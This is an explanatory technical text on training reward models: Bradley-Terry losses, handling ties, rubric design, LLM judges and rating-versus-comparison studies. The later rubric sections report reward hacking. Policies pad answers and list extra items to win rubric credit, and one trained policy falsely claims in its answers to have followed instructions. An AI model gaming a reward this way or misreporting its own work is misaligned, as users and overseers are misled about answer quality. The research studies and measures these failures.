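Labellers can say how much better an answer is as well as which one is better. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked theirs to choose "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which they recorded as a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss ignores $m$. A margin loss, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts it inside the logistic function, while the scaled loss that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues introduced multiplies by it outside:

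$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

For a pair labelled "much better", the three losses push on the gap as follows:

| Current gap Δ | Ordinary | Margin, m = 3 | Scaled, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 2.64 |

The margin loss keeps pushing the gap wider with considerable force until it is well past 3. Its weakness is that $m$ counts steps on a labelling scale while Δ is in log odds, and one step need not equal one unit. The scaled loss is equivalent to training the critic on each "much better" pair three times, so it doesn't set a target size for the gap.

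Scaling changes what a gap between two scores means. Suppose seven people find A slightly better than B and three find B much better than A. If a developer trained on these ten votes separately, counting each strong preference three times as much as a slight one, B would win by 9 to 7. That may be a better guide to usefulness, since it gives strong feelings more weight, but the gap no longer predicts how people will vote.

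Critics trained from the same language model scored 91.5% on RewardBench with the ordinary loss, 91.5% with the margin loss and 92.7% with the scaled loss. The scaled loss also did best, by a slightly smaller amount, when Wang, Bukharin and colleagues started from a critic they had trained on ratings. These results come from one data set and one benchmark, so they are modest evidence for the scaled loss, and they give little reason to use a margin. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it saw diminishing improvements after scaling. He adds that no method of using preference strength has become standard. Most developers still keep only the winner, even when their labellers used a scale with eight steps.

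The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings of several answers. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the labeller picks the best answer from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an answer's chance of being picked is proportional to its strength. For the kettle answers, the chance of the ranking A, B, C is 21/31 × 9/10, or about 61%. With only two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Lambert gives Starling, an early family of open models, as an example of the use of Plackett-Luce.

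The Bradley-Terry model can't represent ties, because the probabilities of the two possible winners add up to 1. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues therefore didn't let labellers call two answers equal, though they could reject both as invalid. The team hoped that having to choose would make labellers look harder at small differences. Ties still appeared when the team averaged the three closest votes on each pair and rounded the result, so votes of −1, −1 and 1 became 0. The team dropped these pairs, which were 22% of the total, and also removed the pairs with the widest disagreement, as in HelpSteer2. Together these steps raised agreement from a weighted kappa of 0.489 to 0.878, but they left few examples of two equally good answers in the critic's training data.

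Developers who want to keep ties can count each one as half a win for each answer. The loss on a tied pair is then smallest when the two scores are equal. A more explicit model assumes that labellers call a tie when the perceived score difference falls between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, two equally good answers tie 24% of the time, and answers whose scores differ by 2 tie 11% of the time. This is ordinal regression applied to comparisons, with "equally good" as the middle category.

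### Other losses on the same pairs

The Bradley-Terry loss is not the only way to train a critic on pairs. In 2024, Liu, Zeng and colleagues, in *Skywork-Reward*, trained a critic with 27 billion parameters on about 80,000 pairs, changing only the loss, and tested each version on RewardBench. Four of the eight losses show the range:

| Loss | What it rewards | Overall | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
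| Bradley-Terry | a wide gap, with less and less benefit | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.0 |
| Hinge | a gap of at least a set size | 93.3 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Margin squared error | a gap of exactly a set size | 92.3 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | a high score for every winner and a low one for every loser | 87.6 | 74.9 | 94.0 |

The other four losses, all modified versions of Bradley-Terry, scored between 92.9 and 93.7. Differences of a few tenths of a point on one test set mean little, particularly as some training prompts overlapped with the test prompts. The comparison is more convincing evidence that the two losses with a fixed target did worse.

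Margin squared error penalizes a critic for being too confident about an easy pair as well as for being wrong about a hard one. Pointwise cross-entropy has a more basic problem. It treats "won" and "lost" as properties of a single answer, although the worse of two excellent answers may be better than the better of two poor ones. This probably explains why it collapsed on ordinary chat. It scored highest of all eight losses on safety, where the labels are closer to absolute judgments because the winner is often the answer that correctly refuses or helps.

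Sun and Shen are more favourable to this kind of classifier. They prove that a method built on ordinary classifiers can also recover the right order, and they compared the approaches in more than 12,000 experimental setups. The argument works best when all the answers to a prompt face similarly strong opponents, because an answer's win rate then rises with its score. This no longer holds if the data set mostly pairs strong answers with each other. Bradley-Terry doesn't need that condition because it takes the opponent into account.

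### What the model assumes

A Bradley-Terry critic gives each answer one number, although people care about several qualities and weigh them differently. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that such a score tends to reflect the majority's preferences. For about 550,000 comparisons, they subtracted the rejected answer's hidden state from the preferred answer's. They found the directions in which these differences varied most, and used each direction as the last layer of a separate critic.

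On a test of personalised preferences, an ordinary critic built on a 2-billion-parameter model picked the more user-friendly answer 50.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The best of 100 directions scored 79.8%. For humour, the figures were 69.0% and 96.4%. Luo and colleagues picked the best direction using the test questions themselves, which inflates its score. But the best of 100 random guessers would be expected to score only about 65% on a test of 80 questions, so the comparisons contained information about separate qualities that was lost in a single score. This loss did little harm to overall accuracy on RewardBench, where the ordinary critic scored 73.3% and the best direction 73.5%.

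Giving each answer a single score also forces preferences to be transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's limits because people's preferences are not transitive. The model even requires A to beat C by a wider margin than it beats B. A group's preferences can violate transitivity even when each member's are consistent. Suppose one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, so it captures none of the labellers' preferences.

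The last assumption is that it doesn't matter who is voting. The model treats 7 votes in 10 for A as the choices of ten similar people who each had a 70% chance of choosing A. Seven people who would always choose A and three who never would give the same count, so the model can't be used to tell the two cases apart. Differences in taste can also produce the result for the kettle answers, in which A beats C only 8 times in 10. For example, six of ten people might rank the answers A, B, C, while two rank them B, C, A, one ranks them A, C, B, and one ranks them B, A, C. If they all vote by their rankings, A beats B 7 times in 10, B beats C 9 times and A beats C 8 times. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits these votes, even though nobody made a mistake.

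### What training recovers when the assumptions fail

Pukdee and colleagues start from the votes and ask what the Bradley-Terry loss learns from them, without assuming that true scores exist. Let $q$ be the actual share of votes that $y$ wins against $y'$, and $p_\theta$ the share that the critic predicts. They prove that the loss equals:

$$L(\theta) = C + Z\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p_\theta\big)\Big]$$

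$C$ and $Z$ don't depend on the critic. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted share equals the actual one and grows as the difference between them increases. If some set of scores can match all the vote shares, and the critic is flexible enough to represent it, minimising the loss finds them. Otherwise it finds the closest shares that any set of scores can produce, such as the 62%, 82% and 88% for the kettle answers.

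The average runs over the pairs that people compared, so the compromise depends on which pairs the developer collected. If people had compared A and C ten times as often as the other pairs, with the same vote shares, the best fit would predict 57%, 77% and 81%, and A's lead over B would be about two fifths smaller. When the model is wrong, collecting more votes on some pairs changes the best fit as well as making the estimate more precise.

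The team checked the theorem on two artificial sets of preferences, one that the Bradley-Terry model could fit and one that it couldn't. Both sets had the same best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, and with 131,072 comparisons, the critics came close to those scores in both cases. Their predicted vote shares were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points where the model fitted and 6.6 where it didn't. More data reduced both errors, but it can't remove the part caused by the model's poor fit.

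Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the model is exactly right: for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two separate sources, independently of each other. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that each source produces a given answer, the odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are:

$$\frac{p_+(y \mid x)\,p_-(y' \mid x)}{p_+(y' \mid x)\,p_-(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r(x, y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

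A developer can produce votes that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. An answer's score is then the log of the ratio between the strong model's probability of writing it and the weak model's. If the strong model has a habit that doesn't help anyone, such as opening with a compliment, the critic will learn to reward it. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the score measures usefulness.

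The condition fails when somebody makes the winner by editing the loser, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may not suit such data. It could still suit them, because data can fit the model without meeting the condition. If each prompt has only two answers, the model can match any split vote with some gap between their scores, so the votes on a single prompt can't show that the model is wrong. Its assumptions matter later, when the critic has to rank sixteen new answers that nobody compared.

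Even when the model is right, the comparisons have to link the answers. Suppose people compared A with B and C with D, but never compared anything across the two pairs. We couldn't tell from the votes how the scores in one pair relate to those in the other, just as we can't between prompts. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a data set avoids such gaps and call this its connectivity. They trained simple critics on 10,000 pairs from each of four public data sets and tested them on general requests. Two sets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test questions and gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. SHP had the highest connectivity and reached 78.4%, although its critics gave answers smaller score differences. Training data of the same kind as the test did best, at 82.2%. Four data sets can't establish a general rule, and another critic supplied the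 test labels, so these accuracies measure agreement with that critic rather than with people.

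## The case for scoring usefulness by explicit criteria

Labellers asked "Which answer is more useful?" must each decide what usefulness means. One may favour the more complete answer and another the shorter one, and both may fail to check whether the answer is true. A rubric replaces this question with narrower ones and fixes how much each counts. For a question about descaling a kettle, it might ask whether the answer says how long to leave the descaler in. The developer and anyone who disputes the score can then see what it measures.

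Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested what goes into an overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them by language models of the time. One group of crowdworkers graded overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards mattered to them. A separate group said whether each text contained any of ten errors: harmful content, bad grammar, claims beyond what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusal, wrong format, irrelevance, factual mistakes, misuse of information from the request, and self-contradiction. The researchers then fitted a regression of the form:

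$$\text{score} \approx a - \sum_{k=1}^{10} \beta_k e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the text contains error $k$ and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_k$ is the number of points deducted for that error. They used Lasso, a method that sets a weight to zero when it adds little to the prediction.

Six errors kept a weight above zero. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual mistakes and misuse of the request had much smaller weights. The other four errors each occurred in under 1% of texts, so their zero weights don't show that labellers would overlook harmful content.

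The low weight on factual mistakes could mean that labellers didn't mind them or didn't notice them. Labellers agreed less about factual mistakes (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and unreliable labels pull a regression weight towards zero even when the mistakes matter. Either way, a critic trained on these overall scores would learn to penalise refusals far more than factual mistakes.

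A list of criteria doesn't guarantee that labellers will judge each one separately. In the same experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed labellers an answer to a different prompt. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less true, and labellers had instructions to judge truth in absolute terms. They still marked these answers as having more factual mistakes and self-contradictions. The researchers suspect that labellers form a first impression that affects all their ratings.

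### What labellers should mean by "useful"

An answer can seem useful without helping. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told language models to write either confidently or cautiously, without telling the crowdworkers who labelled the answers. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves, and found that the crowdworkers missed more factual mistakes in the confident ones. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, though good answers may sound more confident. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) claims that users' evaluations of language models reflect the users' expectations more than the models' performance.

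Suppose an answer claims that ten minutes in cold lemon juice will remove any limescale. It is short, clear and confident, and its fault appears only when the person looks inside the kettle. Labellers therefore need a definition that refers to what happens after someone acts on the answer. One that would work for most requests is:

> An answer is useful to the extent that the person who asked would get what they wanted by relying on it, without wasted effort or harm they would not have accepted.

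Under this definition, a false statement counts against an answer in proportion to the damage it would do. Extra material counts against the answer if the reader has to search through it to find what they need. A friendly tone counts only if it helps this person with this request. Labellers who can't tell whether a claim is true should look it up or say that they can't tell, because the answer's tone is likely to influence a guess.

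Labellers still have to predict what would happen, and the definition alone won't make them good at it. A rubric breaks the prediction into parts, so a chemist can check the descaler and anyone can check whether the answer mentions rinsing.

### Writing a rubric

A developer first chooses between fixed attributes and criteria written for each prompt. Fixed attributes, like HelpSteer2's five, take little work to set up and mean roughly the same thing for every prompt, but a labeller scoring "correctness" still has to work out which facts matter. Prompt-specific criteria list those facts, but each prompt then needs its own rubric. A developer can also combine the two, using prompt-specific criteria for content and fixed attributes for qualities like clarity.

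Each criterion should then cover one thing that the labeller can observe in the answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports 53,447 cases in which an LLM judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger judges all marked it as unmet. In 32.9% of them, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another 21.1%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. "Recommends a suitable descaler and says how long to use it" should therefore be two criteria, and "discusses timing" should become "says how long to leave the descaler in".

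Most such criteria need only a yes or a no. Criteria that are a matter of degree, such as clarity, need an anchor for each grade, which describes an answer that deserves it. A 2 might mean that a reader could follow the steps at first reading, a 1 that they would have to reread, and a 0 that they would get stuck. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) reports that moving from three grades to two raised agreement between people and LLM judges, measured by macro-F1, by about 20 points, to between 0.72 and 0.76. Much of that gain may be because two grades are easier to match by chance, since random guessing among equally common grades would score about 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three.

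The weights should reflect how much worse off the person would be if the answer failed each criterion. Overlapping criteria distort the weights by counting nearly the same thing more than once, as when a rubric separately rewards rinsing, boiling fresh water afterwards and removing the taste of vinegar. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured which criteria tend to be met together and gave those groups less weight. With GPT-4o as the judge, this raised accuracy from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3% on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs of answers about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The gain amounts to about a dozen of the 350 pairs tested.

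Some errors are too serious for other merits to offset. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on answers about images, uses a veto: an answer that commits a listed error loses all its credit for the other criteria. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, rank criteria instead. Their system, ReVeR, separates hard rules, which an answer passes or fails, from principles, which it meets to a degree from 0 to 100. If an answer passes $n$ hard rules and averages $\bar{p}$ on the principles, its score is:

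$$S = n + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so an answer that passes three hard rules and averages 10 on the principles scores 3.10 and beats one that passes two and averages 90, which scores 2.89. A veto is harsher because it sets the score to zero, even for a good answer that the judge flags by mistake. Vetoes therefore suit only a few clearly defined errors.

Before using the rubric, the developer should run a pilot in which several people and the intended LLM judge score the same answers, and measure agreement on each criterion separately. Agreement on the total can hide disagreement on individual criteria, because differing scores may still add up to similar totals. Three readers in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) agreed more closely on the total than on creativity or natural Korean phrasing. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), replacing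 one human rater with a language model left agreement no lower on 91 of 103 criteria, but a developer would want to know about the other 12.

The pilot should also show which way the judge errs. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found LLM judges stricter than experts about whether an answer met a criterion. GPT-4o-mini was too generous compared with the stronger judges used by Mahmoud and colleagues. On medical answers, it wrongly accepted 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The developer can rewrite a criterion if people disagree about it because of its wording, but rewriting won't help if they disagree because they want different things.

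### A rubric for the kettle question

Suppose two more people answer "How do I descale a kettle?" Answer E is "Boil equal parts white vinegar and water in it, leave for an hour and pour away. Descaling also saves electricity." Answer F is "Pour in one part bleach to ten parts water, leave for an hour, empty it and rinse twice."

| Criterion | Weight | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a descaler that is safe in a kettle | 3 | yes | no |
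| Gives the proportions of descaler and water | 2 | yes | yes |
| Says how long to leave it in | 2 | yes | yes |
| Says to rinse the kettle before using it again | 2 | no | yes |
| Contains nothing the person didn't need | 1 | no | yes |

With $s_i = 1$ for a yes and 0 for a no, the usual score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad R_E = \frac{3 + 2 + 2}{10} = 0.70, \qquad R_F = \frac{2 + 2 + 2 + 1}{10} = 0.70$$

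The rubric scores answer F, which gives dangerous advice, as highly as answer E, which omits the rinse. A veto on advice that could poison someone would reduce F's score to zero and leave E's at 0.70. Changing the weights would be less reliable, because a long enough list of easy criteria would outweigh any fixed penalty.

### Where the criteria come from

In 2026, developers have four main sources of criteria: people, the prompt, candidate answers and preference data.

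Rubrics written by people have the best record. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs of answers in which surface features such as formatting tend to mislead judges. GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model, picked the right answer in 55.2% of pairs with no rubric, 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% with rubrics written by human experts. The judge was the same each time, so the difference comes from the better criteria. But someone has to write a rubric for every prompt, which is impractical when training on tens of thousands of prompts.

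The cheapest alternative is to have a language model write a rubric from the prompt. This can be worse than no rubric. Shen and colleagues found that it cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%, which is lower than guessing. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, compared three judges with and without a generated rubric, using RewardBench and its harder 2025 successor, RewardBench 2:

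| Judge | RewardBench, no rubric | RewardBench, generated rubric | RewardBench 2, no rubric | RewardBench 2, generated rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.39 | 78.01 | 57.04 | 50.63 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 85.46 | 79.37 | 62.01 | 60.79 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.66 | 88.00 | 68.27 | 68.69 |

The result for Rubric-ARM-8B is the most damaging, because its developers trained a rubric writer and a judge to work together, and the judge did better without the rubrics. Yue and colleagues had a language model classify failures by the Qwen judge. The most common causes were missing criteria (34.2%) and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid (24.1%). A model that writes criteria given only the prompt has to predict how the answers will differ. If it predicts wrongly, the judge may miss a difference it would otherwise have detected.

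Yue and colleagues replaced the rubrics with another form of written guidance, one reusable guide for each kind of task, containing a procedure and some principles. This raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 to 70.48. A language model wrote each guide from 100 labelled cases from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning patterns in that benchmark's pairs.

Criteria can also come from candidate answers. Shen and colleagues show a language model the prompt and eight sample answers and ask it to propose criteria. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to separate them. The method also removes duplicates and any criterion that favours a weak model's answers over a strong model's. With the resulting rubrics, GPT-4o scored 73.3% on JudgeBench, and its score on a large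 set of human preferences rose from 67.1% to 73.7%. Showing the model the samples without splitting or filtering the criteria lowered the human-preference score to 64.7%. The filter that compares strong and weak models may keep criteria that reward the strong model's habits, a risk also described in the Bradley-Terry section.

Support Vector Rubrics learns its criteria from preferences. A language model looks at thousands of pairs in which one answer won and proposes criteria that tell the winner from the loser, which go into a shared bank of about 1,000. For each new prompt $x$, a small network selects the criteria that apply, and a judge compares the two answers on each of them. The method adds up the results:

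$$F(x, y_a, y_b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, y_a, y_b)$$

Here $z_i$ is positive if answer $y_a$ does better on criterion $i$, $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to the prompt. Training fits $w$ and $\alpha$ with $\log(1 + e^{-F})$ as the main loss. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $F$ in place of the score difference, so the method is a Bradley-Terry model with human-readable inputs. After each round, the method finds pairs it still gets wrong or nearly wrong and proposes new criteria for them.

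With these rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as with human rubrics, although its verdicts differed between the two on 26.8% of pairs. In one pair, where the user wanted help polishing a personal statement, the judge chose a neat list of suggestions under the learned criteria but correctly chose the rewritten statement under the human rubric. Weighting the selected criteria equally, instead of using the learned weights, lowered accuracy to 64.3%. When the judge scored each answer separately, as a critic has to, accuracy was 79.7%.

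Results on other tests were mixed. Skywork in this table is a single-number critic from the same series as the 2024 critic described earlier.

| Test | Skywork | GPT-OSS-120B alone | With learned rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, precise instruction following | 64.1 | 67.5 | 81.9 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 96.7 | 83.3 | 72.4 |
| RewardBench, safety | 95.7 | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| Average of all twelve tests | 90.3 | 87.0 | 87.2 |

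On instruction following, adding rubrics improved the same judge's score by 14.4 points. The 17.8-point lead over Skywork overstates the rubrics' contribution, because Skywork has only 8 billion parameters and the judge used with the rubrics is much larger. Precise instructions suit rubrics well because each requirement can become a criterion. On safety, the rubrics made the judge about 9 to 11 points worse. Sun and colleagues point out that Skywork had dedicated safety training, but this can't explain why their own judge did better without the rubrics.

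### From verdicts to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to turn a rubric into one number. In explicit aggregation, an LLM judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a program computes the weighted sum, as in the kettle example. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall score. With explicit aggregation, you can see why an answer lost points. Implicit aggregation lets the judge penalize a serious omission heavily, but it brings back some of the vagueness the rubric was meant to remove.

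With explicit aggregation, the judge can still read the whole rubric at once or take one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate questions for its main results, to avoid the halo effect that Hosking and colleagues suspected in their labellers. Separate questions take more computation, since ten criteria require ten judgements for every answer the policy writes.

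A trained critic can reduce this cost. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdicts from the hidden states of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On science answers, the classifier's macro-F1 was 0.835, compared with 0.443 when the same model wrote out its verdicts. Used as a reward, the classifier raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts reached 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long. When people checked 600 GPT-4o verdicts from another of the team's data sets, weighted agreement was 90.9%, and most disagreements were about softer criteria such as completeness and clarity.

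Classifiers like this one output a probability that the answer meets a criterion, and adding these probabilities can unintentionally change how much each criterion counts. Suppose a classifier gives a 95% probability to answers that meet one criterion and 5% to answers that don't, but 60% and 40% for a second criterion. It judges both correctly every time. But meeting the first criterion adds 0.9 to the sum and meeting the second adds only 0.2, so a policy gains 4.5 times as much from the first even if their official weights are equal. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies this problem in rubric rewards. Rounding each probability to yes or no fixes it, but discards information about the classifier's uncertainty.

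The choice of judge affects the trained policy too. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with the same medical rubrics and five different judges, using implicit aggregation. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the best and worst judge was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. Policies trained for science scored between 0.345 and 0.406 on GPQA Diamond, whose questions have known answers, so the differences between judges don't just depend on which model graded the test.

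Some of the judges also encouraged padding. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the policy's medical answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4%. Averaging two judges' scores worked no better than using the better judge alone. The team's best medical policy, which scored 0.364, came from giving more weight to confident judges and ignoring answers on which the two strongly disagreed.

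### How policies exploit incomplete rubrics

A policy trained on a rubric can gain reward without improving if the judge accepts answers that don't meet the criteria or if the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two problems separately.

Judge error was measured as the share of newly credited criteria, those for which the policy had just started to earn credit, that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training on medical questions, while with GPT-OSS-120B it stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge therefore removes most of this problem, though the three stronger judges may share some mistakes.

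Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubric. LLM judges that used the rubric still preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained policy improved most on completeness and on criteria about whether something is present, but got worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. LLM judges usually favour long answers, so the preference of the judges without the rubric is harder to dismiss as bias against the trained policy.

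In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score on criteria of the kind used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set written by physicians and kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes this drop to the weighted sum. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to get medical help.

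The team then edited the untrained model's answers to see which changes affected the reward. Naming an extra item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. A policy can therefore make up for a missed diagnosis by mentioning more items. Length alone didn't explain the damage, because cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria about the same.

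Their remedy is to group criteria and give credit only when the answer meets the whole group. If $I_k$ is a group, $w_k$ its total weight and $q_i$ is 1 when the answer complies with criterion $i$, the reward becomes:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If the first three kettle criteria are grouped, E still scores 0.70, but F falls to 0.30, because correct proportions and timing are useless with the wrong chemical. In the medical experiment, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which is a point in favour of holistic scoring.

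The full method also adds a failure clause to each group, which cancels the group's credit if the answer makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, better than 26.0 but well below the untrained model's 54.1. The damage also occurred only on some kinds of task. For creative writing, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the policy trained on the ordinary weighted sum.

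Other methods change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training starts, *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the policy can't always rely on the same criteria. The medical experiment suggests keeping some criteria out of training with any of these methods, because the score that the policy had trained on didn't show the damage.

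### Good rubrics, accurate critics and better policies

Liu and Wang tested whether a rubric that resembles an expert's also predicts preferences well and trains a good policy. ReVeR's rubric writer first learned to imitate a stronger model that saw only the prompt. The researchers then trained it further by rewarding it whenever its rubric led the judge to score the preferred answer higher.

This second stage raised average accuracy on preference tests from 68.1% to 69.1%, but it made the rubrics less similar to those of experts. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, similarity fell from 46.3 to 38.1 for instruction following and from 32.1 to 27.0 for chat. General qualities like accuracy replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. This happened partly because the rubric writer received no reward when two answers tied, and graded qualities break ties that yes-or-no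 rules leave.

A critic's accuracy was also a poor guide to how well it worked in training. Rubric-ARM-8B scored 66.3% on the preference tests, compared with 63.9% for Rubric-RM-8B, an earlier critic of the same kind. But when Liu and Wang used each as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy trained with Rubric-ARM-8B averaged 51.8 on their tests of policies, while the one trained with Rubric-RM-8B averaged 55.1. The model had averaged 53.9 before training. Rubric-ARM-8B compares pairs of answers, which makes it awkward to use as a reward for single answers, and that may have contributed to the lower score.

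The failed policy had learned to praise its own answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, 56 of its 541 answers explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, up from one before training. Its strict IFEval score fell from 72.1 to 63.4. Its score on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares whole answers, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of that gain disappeared after a correction for style.

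ReVeR's judge avoids this trick by running code. One prompt required the letter "p" at least 15 times, and both ReVeR and Rubric-ARM-8B turned this requirement into the same criterion. One answer contained 16 and the other 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a program and chose the correct answer in all six attempts, while Rubric-ARM-8B's judge only read the answers and chose the wrong one every time.

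## Whether ratings and comparisons record the same judgement

If ratings and comparisons record the same judgement, a developer who needs only the order of the answers can collect whichever is cheaper. Someone who rates one answer about a kettle 4 and another 2 should also choose the first when comparing them. Two studies tested this and got results that look contradictory. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that in 59.4% of pairs, the preference implied by people's ratings differed from the one people stated. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two answers' helpfulness ratings and labellers' stated preference.

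### Ratings and comparisons from different people

Bansal and colleagues used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and chose the first, the second or "equal". The team combined three people's labels for each item, then checked whether the answer with the higher rating had also won the comparison:

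| Preference implied by ratings | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First better | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second better | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. For another 45.0%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The two formats gave opposite winners for only 14.2%. When both gave a winner, it was the same one about two times in three.

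GPT-3.5 labelled about 42,000 pairs in both formats, and its labels disagreed for 58% of them (the paper's introduction swaps this figure with the one for people). Only 8.9% were cases where the two formats picked opposite winners. The team showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed, so some of its ties come from sensitivity to order.

Many of the pairs probably contained answers of similar quality, because the same model wrote both. People also rated about 80% of the answers above 4, and often gave a 7, which makes equal ratings likely. Bansal and colleagues found that the average rating gap was larger for pairs on which ratings and comparisons agreed.

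Ties don't explain all of the disagreement. Two groups choosing at random, with the same overall frequencies as these labellers, would match on 33% of pairs, not far below 40.6%. But people making comparisons also disagreed with each other. Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and got 62.7%. Scoring the table the same way gives 63.1%, so the ratings predicted the comparisons about as well as another person's comparisons did.

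These two figures aren't fully comparable, because the table compares three people's labels with three others', which should reduce the noise. Still, the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary disagreement between people. That would take two groups of people comparing the same pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has suitable data, with 25 ratings per answer and 25 comparisons per pair for the same 50 open-ended prompts. Splitting the comparisons of each pair into two groups would show how often the groups disagree when both make comparisons.

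Bansal and colleagues also had labellers rate the two answers in a pair side by side. These ratings implied a different preference from the separate ratings for 58% of 500 pairs, even though both used the same scale. The researchers suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two answers. In one case, labellers who compared the answers preferred the denser one, while those who rated them marked it down for its density. If this explanation is right, seeing the other answer matters more than whether labellers rate the answers or choose between them. Noisy labels could also explain the disagreement.

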